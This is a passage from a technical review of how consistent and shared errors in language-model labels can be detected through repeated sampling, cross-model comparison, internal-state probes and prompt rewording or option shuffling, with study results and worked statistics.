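The smaller supervisor's unanimous answers are wrong 20% of the time, and the larger one's are wrong 12.5% of the time. But a quarter of the smaller supervisor's errors are unanimous, compared with half of the larger one's. A better supervisor's unanimous labels can therefore be more accurate even though checking for disagreement catches a smaller share of its errors. Real models do not always improve in this way. For example, the full GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but not more accurate.

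### How detectors perform on stable errors

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on two sets of answers. One set contained only stable errors and the other only inconsistent errors, and both had the same numbers of right and wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
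| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether the model's answer is right. It needs training examples with known answers.

The fall in semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.46 follows largely from how the researchers chose the errors. If every stable error has an entropy of zero, a correct answer can tie with it but can never have lower entropy. The AUROC then cannot exceed 0.5, and it equals half the share of correct answers that are unanimous. A score of 0.46 would mean that about 92% of the correct answers were unanimous. Two of the eight AUROCs for semantic entropy on stable errors were slightly above 0.5, so a few of these errors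 must have varied when the researchers measured their entropy.

The other detectors provide better evidence that stable errors are hard to find, because they do not use agreement. All of them did worse on stable errors, including the probes, which were trained on labelled examples. Stable errors apparently resemble correct answers more closely than inconsistent errors do, judging by the model's probabilities and activations. They still differ somewhat from correct answers, since the better probe had an AUROC of 0.79.

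### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi measured what this does to their errors with the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a question, and $n_a$ of them are the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

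Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney four times and Melbourne twice. The index is $(4 \times 3 + 2 \times 1)/(6 \times 5)$, or 0.47. If all six wrong answers were Sydney, it would be 1. The index leaves out right answers, so a high value does not necessarily mean an error is stable. A model that answers Canberra six times and Sydney twice also has an index of 1.

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training and size as well, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Qwen3 models avoid this problem because the user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights. Althoubi sampled two of them eight times per question in each mode:

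| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Several of the increases could be due to chance, so their consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single row, though both models come from one family. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 distinct answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on. GPQA has the same four options in both modes, so the increase there means that wrong answers became more concentrated on particular options. A fixed preference for certain option positions cannot explain the increase, because the weights and the prompt stayed the same.

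Reasoning may solve the easier questions and leave harder ones on which wrong answers are naturally more alike, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that each mode had answered wrongly at least twice. The index rose in nine of the ten comparisons, by a median of 0.12, and the tenth had too few questions left.

More concentrated errors should make voting less effective, but reasoning also greatly reduced the number of errors. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors for both the reasoning models and the others.

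Agreement was a somewhat worse confidence score with reasoning on. On pooled data from the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. Within individual benchmarks, though, agreement did better with reasoning off on only three of the five. If a weak supervisor can reason, it should usually be allowed to, because fewer of its labels will be wrong, but disagreement may reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors.

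### A fixed preference for each question

When many samples agree on a wrong answer, the model may have a lasting bias toward that answer, or something specific to that run may have made the samples alike. Only a lasting bias would reliably produce the same error in a new run.

The simulations by Zhang and colleagues point mainly to lasting preferences. Giving each question its own preferred wrong answers reproduced most of the agreement in GPT-4.1's wrong majorities and essentially all of it for five open models. For GPT-4.1, spreading the wrong votes evenly over the possible wrong answers reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement, and using one set of preferences for the whole benchmark also matched poorly. On GPQA, where such a set amounts to a habit of choosing certain letters, it reproduced only slightly more agreement than spreading the votes evenly. The preferences therefore depend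 mostly on the question.

The data cannot establish that GPT-4.1's wrong answers have an additional cause, because Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, while Zhang and colleagues used one fixed procedure for the open models. Variation between prompts is a plausible explanation for the shortfall in agreement on AIME, since the simulation more than accounted for it when preferences could vary from run to run.

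Variation between participants' runs also limits what we can infer when nearly all the samples in one run agree. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-4.1 mini runs on the same GPQA question. Even when at least 98% of the samples agreed, the most common answer differed in 17% of pairs. Some errors that appear stable may therefore be stable only under a particular prompt.

### Missed questions on the LSAT

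*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test, sampling five answers to each of 1,037 five-option questions. Ku reports that when the strongest models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times.

The published counts support this only for the errors that remained after voting. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a vote over its five answers corrected 18 of them, so at most about ten of the errors can have appeared in all five answers. For Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, voting corrected 9 to 14 of roughly 25 to 30 wrong first answers.

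Unanimous answers were also very reliable on this test. GPT-5 gave five matching answers on about 962 questions, and at most ten of those answers were wrong, so at least about 99% were right. Stable errors were a large share of GPT-5's remaining errors after voting but a tiny share of its unanimous answers. On GPQA, by contrast, nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong. The proportion of errors that are stable can differ greatly from the proportion of stable answers that are wrong, and someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous label needs to know the second.

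The study's two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, are more like weak supervisors than the six larger models are. Their first answers were right 59% and 64% of the time. They gave five matching answers on only 35% and 45% of the questions, compared with 89% to 95% for the larger models, so disagreement can flag many more of a small model's labels. Voting corrected 98 of the 7B model's first answers but replaced 58 right ones with wrong ones.

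### Possible causes

Stable errors may come from training data. If many documents contain the same misconception, a model could learn it as firmly as a fact. Tan and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it. If it is right, models from different companies should often share stable errors, because their training data overlap. They do share some, but we would also expect this if some questions had an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

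A model may repeat some errors because it lacks information. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They counted answers that were wrong, clinically dangerous and highly consistent under repeated sampling. These made up 8.0% of answers when the models saw only the question, and 1.6% when they also saw a short explanation by a clinician. But the clinicians wrote the explanations to support the correct option, so the explanations may have largely given the answer away. Passages retrieved from a radiology website lowered the figure only to 5.7%, and a more elaborate retrieval system left it at 8.0%.

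The other main suspected cause is post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions. Ding suggests that it explains GPT-4.1's high agreement but did not test this. Althoubi cites work by Saha and colleagues, who found that a form of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers narrowed the range of reasoning steps that models produced. But they studied only reasoning that led to correct answers, so their finding does not show that the training makes wrong answers more alike.

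A direct test would be to sample the same questions from a model before and after post-training and count the stable errors. Neither Ding nor Althoubi did this. The Qwen3 comparison is good evidence that writing out reasoning makes errors more concentrated, but it doesn't measure the effects of training because both modes used the same weights. The evidence about what makes errors more alike is currently better than the evidence about why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

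### People who repeat themselves

Human supervisors also give wrong answers consistently and with confidence. To explain this, the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012) that people answer a two-choice question by bringing a few considerations to mind and choosing the answer that most of them favour. The more the considerations agree, the more confident people feel, much as if they had taken a small vote and used the vote share as a confidence score.

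Koriat argues that people draw on largely the same pool of considerations, so the most popular answer tends to be the one that each person gives most consistently and confidently. Confidence is therefore a useful guide when the popular answer is right, but when it was wrong, Koriat found that people who chose it were more confident than people who chose the right answer. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired people up and took the more confident person's answer. This worked well on questions that most people got right, but on questions that most people got wrong it did worse than relying on the better member of the pair. A human supervisor's confidence ratings may therefore have the same weakness as a vote share, since both can be high when the answer is wrong.

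A second guess from the same person helps a little when the answer is a number. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then asked them without warning for a second guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

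A simple model explains the difference. Suppose a guess has three sources of error: a bias $b$ that everyone shares, a personal bias with variance $\sigma_u^2$, and momentary noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{one guess: } b^2 + \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

$$\text{one person, two guesses: } b^2 + \sigma_u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_e^2$$

$$\text{two people, one guess each: } b^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_e^2$$

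Asking the same person again reduces only the noise, while asking someone else also reduces personal bias. Asking the same person therefore gives $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2)$ times the benefit of asking someone else. If that ratio is a tenth, personal bias accounts for nine tenths of the variation between people's guesses. In practice, people probably remember their first guess and stay close to it, which would explain why waiting three weeks helped. A language model sampled in a fresh conversation doesn't have access to its earlier answer, so waiting would make no difference.

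Neither method reduces $b$, the bias that everyone shares. The same applies to language models. Repeated sampling averages out noise, and a second model may reveal errors peculiar to the supervisor, but neither reveals an error that both models make. The value of a second model therefore depends on how many of the supervisor's stable errors it does not share.

### Asking a different model

Many stable errors seem to be specific to one model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. But Llama-3.1-70B is five times larger, so it presumably answered many of these questions correctly. The figure would probably be higher for two models of similar ability.

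In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested models of similar size. Their score is the average dissimilarity between one model's answers and those of a group of models. For short answers that either match or don't, this is the fraction of answer pairs that differ. If a supervisor answers Sydney every time, while three of four other models answer Canberra and the fourth answers Sydney, the supervisor's answers never differ from each other but differ from the other models' answers 75% of the time.

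One experiment compared ten samples from one model with ten samples from five models, two from each. The five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from different companies. Using all five raised the average AUROC on every benchmark, by as much as 0.15 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The advantage was greatest where self-agreement was least informative. Among the 5% of answers with the most self-agreement, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

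The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, school mathematics and questions about scientific papers. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that right answers on these tasks can take several forms, so models may disagree even when they are all correct. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, so the gain there may also be smaller because several models gave the same wrong answer.

The method also helped with larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but it did not make their errors easy to detect. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

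### Errors that models share

Much larger comparisons show that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

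Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models with different names may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

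These figures do not contradict the 9.6% overlap, because they answer a different question. The chance that a second model repeats the supervisor's error is

$$P(\text{second model wrong} \mid \text{supervisor wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

If the second model correctly answers 80% of the questions the supervisor gets wrong, and chooses the supervisor's wrong answer on half of the rest, it repeats 10% of the supervisor's errors. Kim and colleagues measured only how often models choose the same answer when both are wrong. A more accurate second model is wrong less often, but when both are wrong, it is more likely to choose the supervisor's answer.

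Questions with tempting wrong options are a harder test. Ding compared the majority answers of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The last column below allows for each model's tendency to choose certain letters:

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

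The excess for Opus could be due to chance, but the excesses for Haiku and Sonnet are unlikely to be. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 questions wrong, as it did on GPQA overall, then Sonnet repeated ten of roughly 24 errors. Each model's repeated answers also tended to agree closely on the shared errors, so combining self-agreement with cross-model agreement would have missed many of them. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. On one of those six, they all chose the same option, so the answer key may be wrong.

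Models are much more likely to share an error on some questions than on others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. A second model's answer would therefore help with some of these questions, but not with those where all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

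In the radiology study, Wind and colleagues found that all three models in a panel chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. Dangerous errors also clustered on particular questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, 53% to 97% of the 34 models chose an option that could lead to serious harm.

### Accuracy or independence

An obvious way to avoid shared errors is to choose a second model from a different family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tests this with 15 open models that judge whether claims are true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

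$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If the two models each accept 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they will both accept about 13% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11%. Lowering both error rates to 20% instead reduces it to just under 10%. A modest improvement in accuracy can therefore help more than a substantial reduction in correlation.

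Choosing models from different families lowered their average correlation but had little effect on the average rate of shared errors. With one kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and the rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. It therefore makes more sense to test a particular pair of models on questions with known answers than to rely on the models coming from different developers.

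Choosing a more accurate second model is a problem for weak supervision, because if people knew a model was more accurate, they could use its labels instead of the supervisor's. The student may well be more accurate, but people use a weak supervisor because nobody can confirm the student's answers. The results of Hamidieh and colleagues are therefore more encouraging than those that depend on a much larger checker, since in one of their tests even a second model less than half the size of the first improved the AUROC.

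### Reading another model's internal states

A second model can also help without producing an answer of its own. Tan and colleagues gave one model's answer to another model, the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's activations as it read the answer. They then took a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe on the original model. With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's stable errors on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained the probes on trivia questions instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

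Larger verifiers helped more. For stable errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised it to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on which one was used, while adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weighting gave the original model no weight. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the verifier's greater knowledge.

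*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* similarly finds that internal states help because probes are more accurate than written answers, not because their errors are more independent. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when the researchers used written answers, and 9.1% when they used probes. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers.

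A detector trained to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claim it had seen in training, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. This drop is a serious limitation for weak labels, because people would have to train the detector on questions they can answer and then rely on it for questions they cannot. A detector that used one model's activations did as well as one that used both.

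## Varying the prompt instead of the random seed

Changing the supervisor's prompt, like asking a second model, is a way to look for errors that the supervisor repeats. Repeated sampling holds the prompt fixed, so anything in it that misleads the supervisor will mislead it every time. An error that depends on a particular word or on the order of the options can look stable until that word or order changes. This may explain why near-unanimous GPT-4.1 mini runs sometimes produced different majority answers when different people had written the prompts.

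### What each kind of variant can reveal

Paraphrasing a question tests whether the supervisor's answer depends on the wording. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had small models rewrite multiple-choice questions by swapping words for synonyms, changing the sentence structure, rebuilding the whole question or adding detail. One question was about which part of the digestive system "first causes chemical changes to food". The synonym version used "gastrointestinal tract" for the digestive system and "chemical modifications" for the changes. A supervisor that answers these two versions differently is probably reacting to the vocabulary.

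Reordering the options tests whether the supervisor prefers certain positions or letters, and Guo and Yang relied on this method for their multiple-choice labels. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to put every option in every position once. Before counting votes, a program has to translate each letter back into the option it stood for. Otherwise, the count will show disagreement for a supervisor that always picks the right option and full agreement for one that always answers B.

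Many prompts also contain a few worked examples (few-shot examples), whose order matters too. Four examples can again be arranged in 24 orders. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that some orders gave nearly the best results then known on a task while others did little better than guessing, and that a good order for one model was not necessarily good for another. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified two of the causes. Models tended to repeat the label of the last examples (recency bias) and the label that appeared most often among them all (majority label bias). If a prompt for sorting film reviews ends with three positive examples, every sample will have the same bias towards "positive". Reordering the examples reveals recency bias, but revealing majority label bias requires replacing some of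 them, because reordering doesn't change how many examples have each label.

Changing the answer format, for instance by asking for the text of an option instead of its letter, can show whether the supervisor chose the option for its content or just its letter. But some formats make a question harder, so a different answer is not always a sign of uncertainty.

Even changes that a person would hardly notice can matter. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied several kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost, on average, under the worst change of each kind:

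| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding means adding characters such as spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. The added context included personas and emotional phrases. The two 8-billion-parameter models, which are the most like weak supervisors, lost far more accuracy from padding than from paraphrasing. A variant that lowers accuracy by 20 points is a poor test of a label, because much of the disagreement it causes comes from making the supervisor worse. Anyone choosing variants can check for such a drop in accuracy on questions with known answers.

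Paraphrases look safe by that standard, but average accuracy can stay steady even when many labels change, as when a paraphrase corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. Romanou and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

### Checking that the question is still the same

A short program can shuffle the answer options, and shuffling preserves the question's meaning unless an option refers to others by position, as "both A and B" does. Paraphrases need more checking. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, asked a model for ten equivalent versions of each question, then asked it whether each version meant the same as the original and discarded those that did not. But a model that misreads a question may also approve a bad paraphrase of it.

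Romanou and colleagues accepted a change if it left the expected answer the same and removed no information needed to find it. A model judged 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled smaller samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets stricter conditions for treating prompts as versions of one measurement. The prompts must have the same task or scoring guide, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By this standard, a prompt with a different answer format is a separate test, and its answers should not be counted in the same vote as those from paraphrases.

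The expanded version of the digestion question shows how a paraphrase could mislead a model. The correct option was saliva in the mouth, and two wrong options were enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine. The expansion asked which organ or region begins the process "through enzyme secretion", which could easily steer a model towards the options that mention enzymes. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as they added more rewordings, and suggested that some had completely destroyed the question's meaning.

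Requiring the same answer to every paraphrase can reject many correct labels, even if few paraphrases change the right answer. Suppose 5% do, and a supervisor answers every paraphrase correctly as written. At least one of ten paraphrases will change the right answer about 40% of the time, so a rule requiring unanimity would reject 40% of this supervisor's correct labels. A rule requiring at least eight matching answers would reject only about 1%. Unanimity is therefore a less sensible requirement for paraphrases than for repeated samples of one prompt.

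Rewording can also reverse the answer without changing the underlying fact. "Is 3691 prime?" and "Does 3691 have a factor besides 1 and itself?" depend on the same fact, but a correct supervisor will answer yes to one and no to the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore had a model compare question-answer pairs instead of answers alone.

### Variation within and between prompts

Suppose a yes-or-no question has four variants, and the supervisor answers yes to them with probability 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.10. If we ask the first variant ten times and ignore the others, yes gets at least eight votes 99% of the time, so the label looks nearly certain. But the average probability of yes across the four variants is only 52.5%. If we ask each variant three times, yes gets a similar majority, at least ten of the 12 votes, about once in a thousand tries.

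Let $p_k$ be the probability of yes under variant $k$, and $\bar p$ the average over $K$ variants. Count yes as 1 and no as 0. The variance of one answer to a randomly chosen variant then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

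For the four variants, the total variance is $0.2494 = 0.0688 + 0.1806$, where the first term is the variance within prompts and the second is the variance between them. Repeated sampling of a single prompt cannot detect the between-prompt variance, which is about 72% of the total.

The split also shows how best to use a fixed number of calls. Suppose the variants are a random sample from all the reasonable wordings, and wordings in general vary as much as these four do. If $W$ is the variance within prompts and $B$ the variance between them, the average answer over $K$ variants with $R$ samples each has variance $B/K + W/(KR)$. Twelve calls then give:

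| Plan | Standard error of the estimated share of yes answers |
|---|---|
| 1 variant, 12 samples | 0.43 |
| 4 variants, 3 samples each | 0.23 |
| 12 variants, 1 sample each | 0.14 |

Using a new wording for every call gives the most precise estimate, but it cannot show whether disagreement comes from the wording or from random sampling. Romanou and colleagues found that, for some models, changes to the prompt accounted for up to half of the variance in whether answers were correct. They ran each prompt only once, so this share may include variation from random sampling, and they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

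Two samples per prompt are enough to separate the variance due to wording from the variance due to random sampling, but only with a correction. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) explains that when each prompt has few samples, random differences between their averages look like effects of wording. Suppose a supervisor chooses between two answers by tossing a fair coin, whatever the wording. With four variants and two samples of each, the variance between the observed shares of one answer will average about 0.094, although the true variance between prompts is zero.

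In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) remove this error by estimating agreement within a prompt only from pairs of separate calls. They replace the variance with the chance that two verdicts disagree, which can be split in the same way and works for any number of possible answers. To test the correction, they gave a Qwen judge identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per prompt and order, the uncorrected estimate of this effect was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005. The correction can also change which supervisor seems more sensitive to wording. Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive than Gemma 3 before the correction (0.025 against 0.019) but less sensitive afterward (0.005 against 0.018).

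Lowering the temperature makes repeated sampling even less informative about wording. Take two equally common wordings, one favouring yes and the other favouring no by the same difference in score, $a$. At temperature $T$, the share of the variance that lies between the wordings is

$$\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{a}{2T}\right)$$

If $a$ is 1, this share is 21% at temperature 1 and 97% at temperature 0.2. The supervisor answers each wording more consistently at the lower temperature, so its answers to the two wordings differ more reliably. Feng and colleagues observed the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but disagreement due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054.

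Some supervisors' answers to the same prompt hardly vary, even at temperature 1. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy and Cost* (2026) tested four models with a scoring prompt from Khan Academy. Repeated calls agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement reflected how the models usually scored, whether or not the scores were correct. Repeated sampling can flag few labels from such a supervisor, so changing the prompt is worth trying.

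### Rewording compared with resampling

Early tests of rewording reported large improvements. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-3, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is older, so the answer is yes, but the model answered no with a probability of 92%. Two paraphrases also got no (97% and 95%), while two others got yes (83% and 94%). The model was confident each time, but its answer changed with the wording, so most of the variation was between prompts.

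SPUQ turns this into a score for the answer to the original prompt. If $y_0$ is that answer and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the answers to the variants, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

where $s$ measures how similar two answers are and $w_i$ measures how similar variant $i$ is to the original prompt. In the Jay-Z example, half of the variants gave the original answer, so the confidence is about 0.5. The weights reduce the influence of paraphrases that stray far from the original, but they are an imperfect safeguard. Deleting "not" changes one word of a question and reverses its meaning.

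Across five models and four question-answering datasets, SPUQ roughly halved the expected calibration error compared with the other methods tested. But Gao and colleagues also varied the temperature, and they chose the settings using 30 labelled examples. Raising the temperature improved calibration too, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rewording.

SAC3 made a more direct comparison between ten rewordings and ten repeated samples from GPT-3.5:

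| Questions | AUROC, repeated samples | AUROC, rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Did this state have a senator from this college? | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The results for primes and senators are less impressive than they look. Every number in the prime test was prime, so "yes" was always correct, and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves. A model that answered "yes" to every reworded question, without checking any number, would have separated the true answers from the false ones perfectly. The senator test has the same weakness because "no" was always correct. The gains of about 0.07 on HotpotQA and Natural Questions are better evidence of how much rewording can help, because those datasets contain varied factual questions.

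Yang and colleagues found that voting over rewordings can make answers less accurate. When Mistral-7B answered ten synonym versions of each question in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its vote share had an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.741 for its own token probabilities. But the most common answer was right 61.9% of the time, while the answer to the original question was right 74.2% of the time. The Brier score, which penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, was only slightly better than if every original answer had been treated as certain (0.512 against 0.517, where lower is better), and on an easier set of questions it was worse.

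It therefore seems better to take the label from the original prompt and use the variants only to score it, as SPUQ does. Bad variants then can't replace a good label, although they can still make it look doubtful.

A more recent comparison gave every method the same number of answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5-mini, on 500 questions from each of three datasets. SPUQ used the original question and four rewritten versions, and the resampling methods drew five answers to the original. Averaging the published AUROCs over the four models gives:

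| Dataset | Rewording: SPUQ | Resampling: text similarity | Resampling: SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.803 | 0.766 | 0.782 |
| HotpotQA | 0.796 | 0.773 | 0.803 |
| CoQA | 0.728 | 0.757 | 0.763 |
| All three | 0.776 | 0.765 | 0.783 |

The text-similarity method is the closest match to SPUQ, because both compare answers by the similarity of their encoded text. SPUQ, which rewords the prompt, did better than this method by only about 0.01 on average. SelfCheck, which looks for contradictions between repeated answers, did slightly better than SPUQ without rewording the prompt. At this budget, how a method compared answers mattered about as much as whether it changed the prompt.

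Rewording questions helped on trivia but did worse on CoQA, where questions are part of a conversation about a passage. Many of them depend on earlier questions to make sense, so they may be harder to reword without changing their meaning.

SteerConf, which also changes the prompt, had the highest average AUROC for open-ended questions, 0.826. It asks each question with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, then combines the agreement between the answers with the model's stated confidence. But a method that repeated one prompt and averaged the stated confidence reached 0.825, so most of SteerConf's advantage over SPUQ probably comes from the stated confidence.

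Prompt variants improve a filter only if they change wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose 750 answers look stable under repeated sampling, and 600 are right and 150 wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. If rewording changes 5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and the filter discards every label that changes, 570 right and 90 wrong labels remain and accuracy rises to 86%. If rewording changes 20% of each, the filter discards 150 labels and accuracy stays at 80%. The AUROCs near 0.8 in the newer comparison suggest that wrong answers usually change more often, but they cover all errors, including those that resampling would also find.

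### Shuffled options and swapped candidates

Position effects are easier to isolate than wording effects, because shuffling the options doesn't change any wording. Ding tested position effects on 48 GPQA questions, with the correct answer at each letter 12 times. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
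|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, original order | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Majority accuracy, shuffled | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Same majority answer in every order | 35% | 56% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% intervals for the two accuracies overlap (0.35 to 0.65 and 0.19 to 0.41). Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. The correct answers were spread evenly over the letters, so a fixed preference for certain letters would lower accuracy about as much in the original order as in a random one.

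The evidence that option order affects individual answers is stronger. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in all three orders on only about 17 of the 48 questions, even though each majority came from 50 samples. Some of the majority answers that changed must have won by close votes. Both models chose D only about 15% or 16% of the time, with or without shuffling, whereas an even spread would be 25%. A high vote share on GPQA therefore partly reflects the positions of the options. A filter could keep only answers that stay the same in every order, but Ding does not report how often those answers were right.

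Model judges have the same problem when they compare two replies. If a judge prefers whichever reply comes first, its repeated answers will all favor reply A in one order and reply B in the other. Asking equally often in each order turns this false certainty into a tie.

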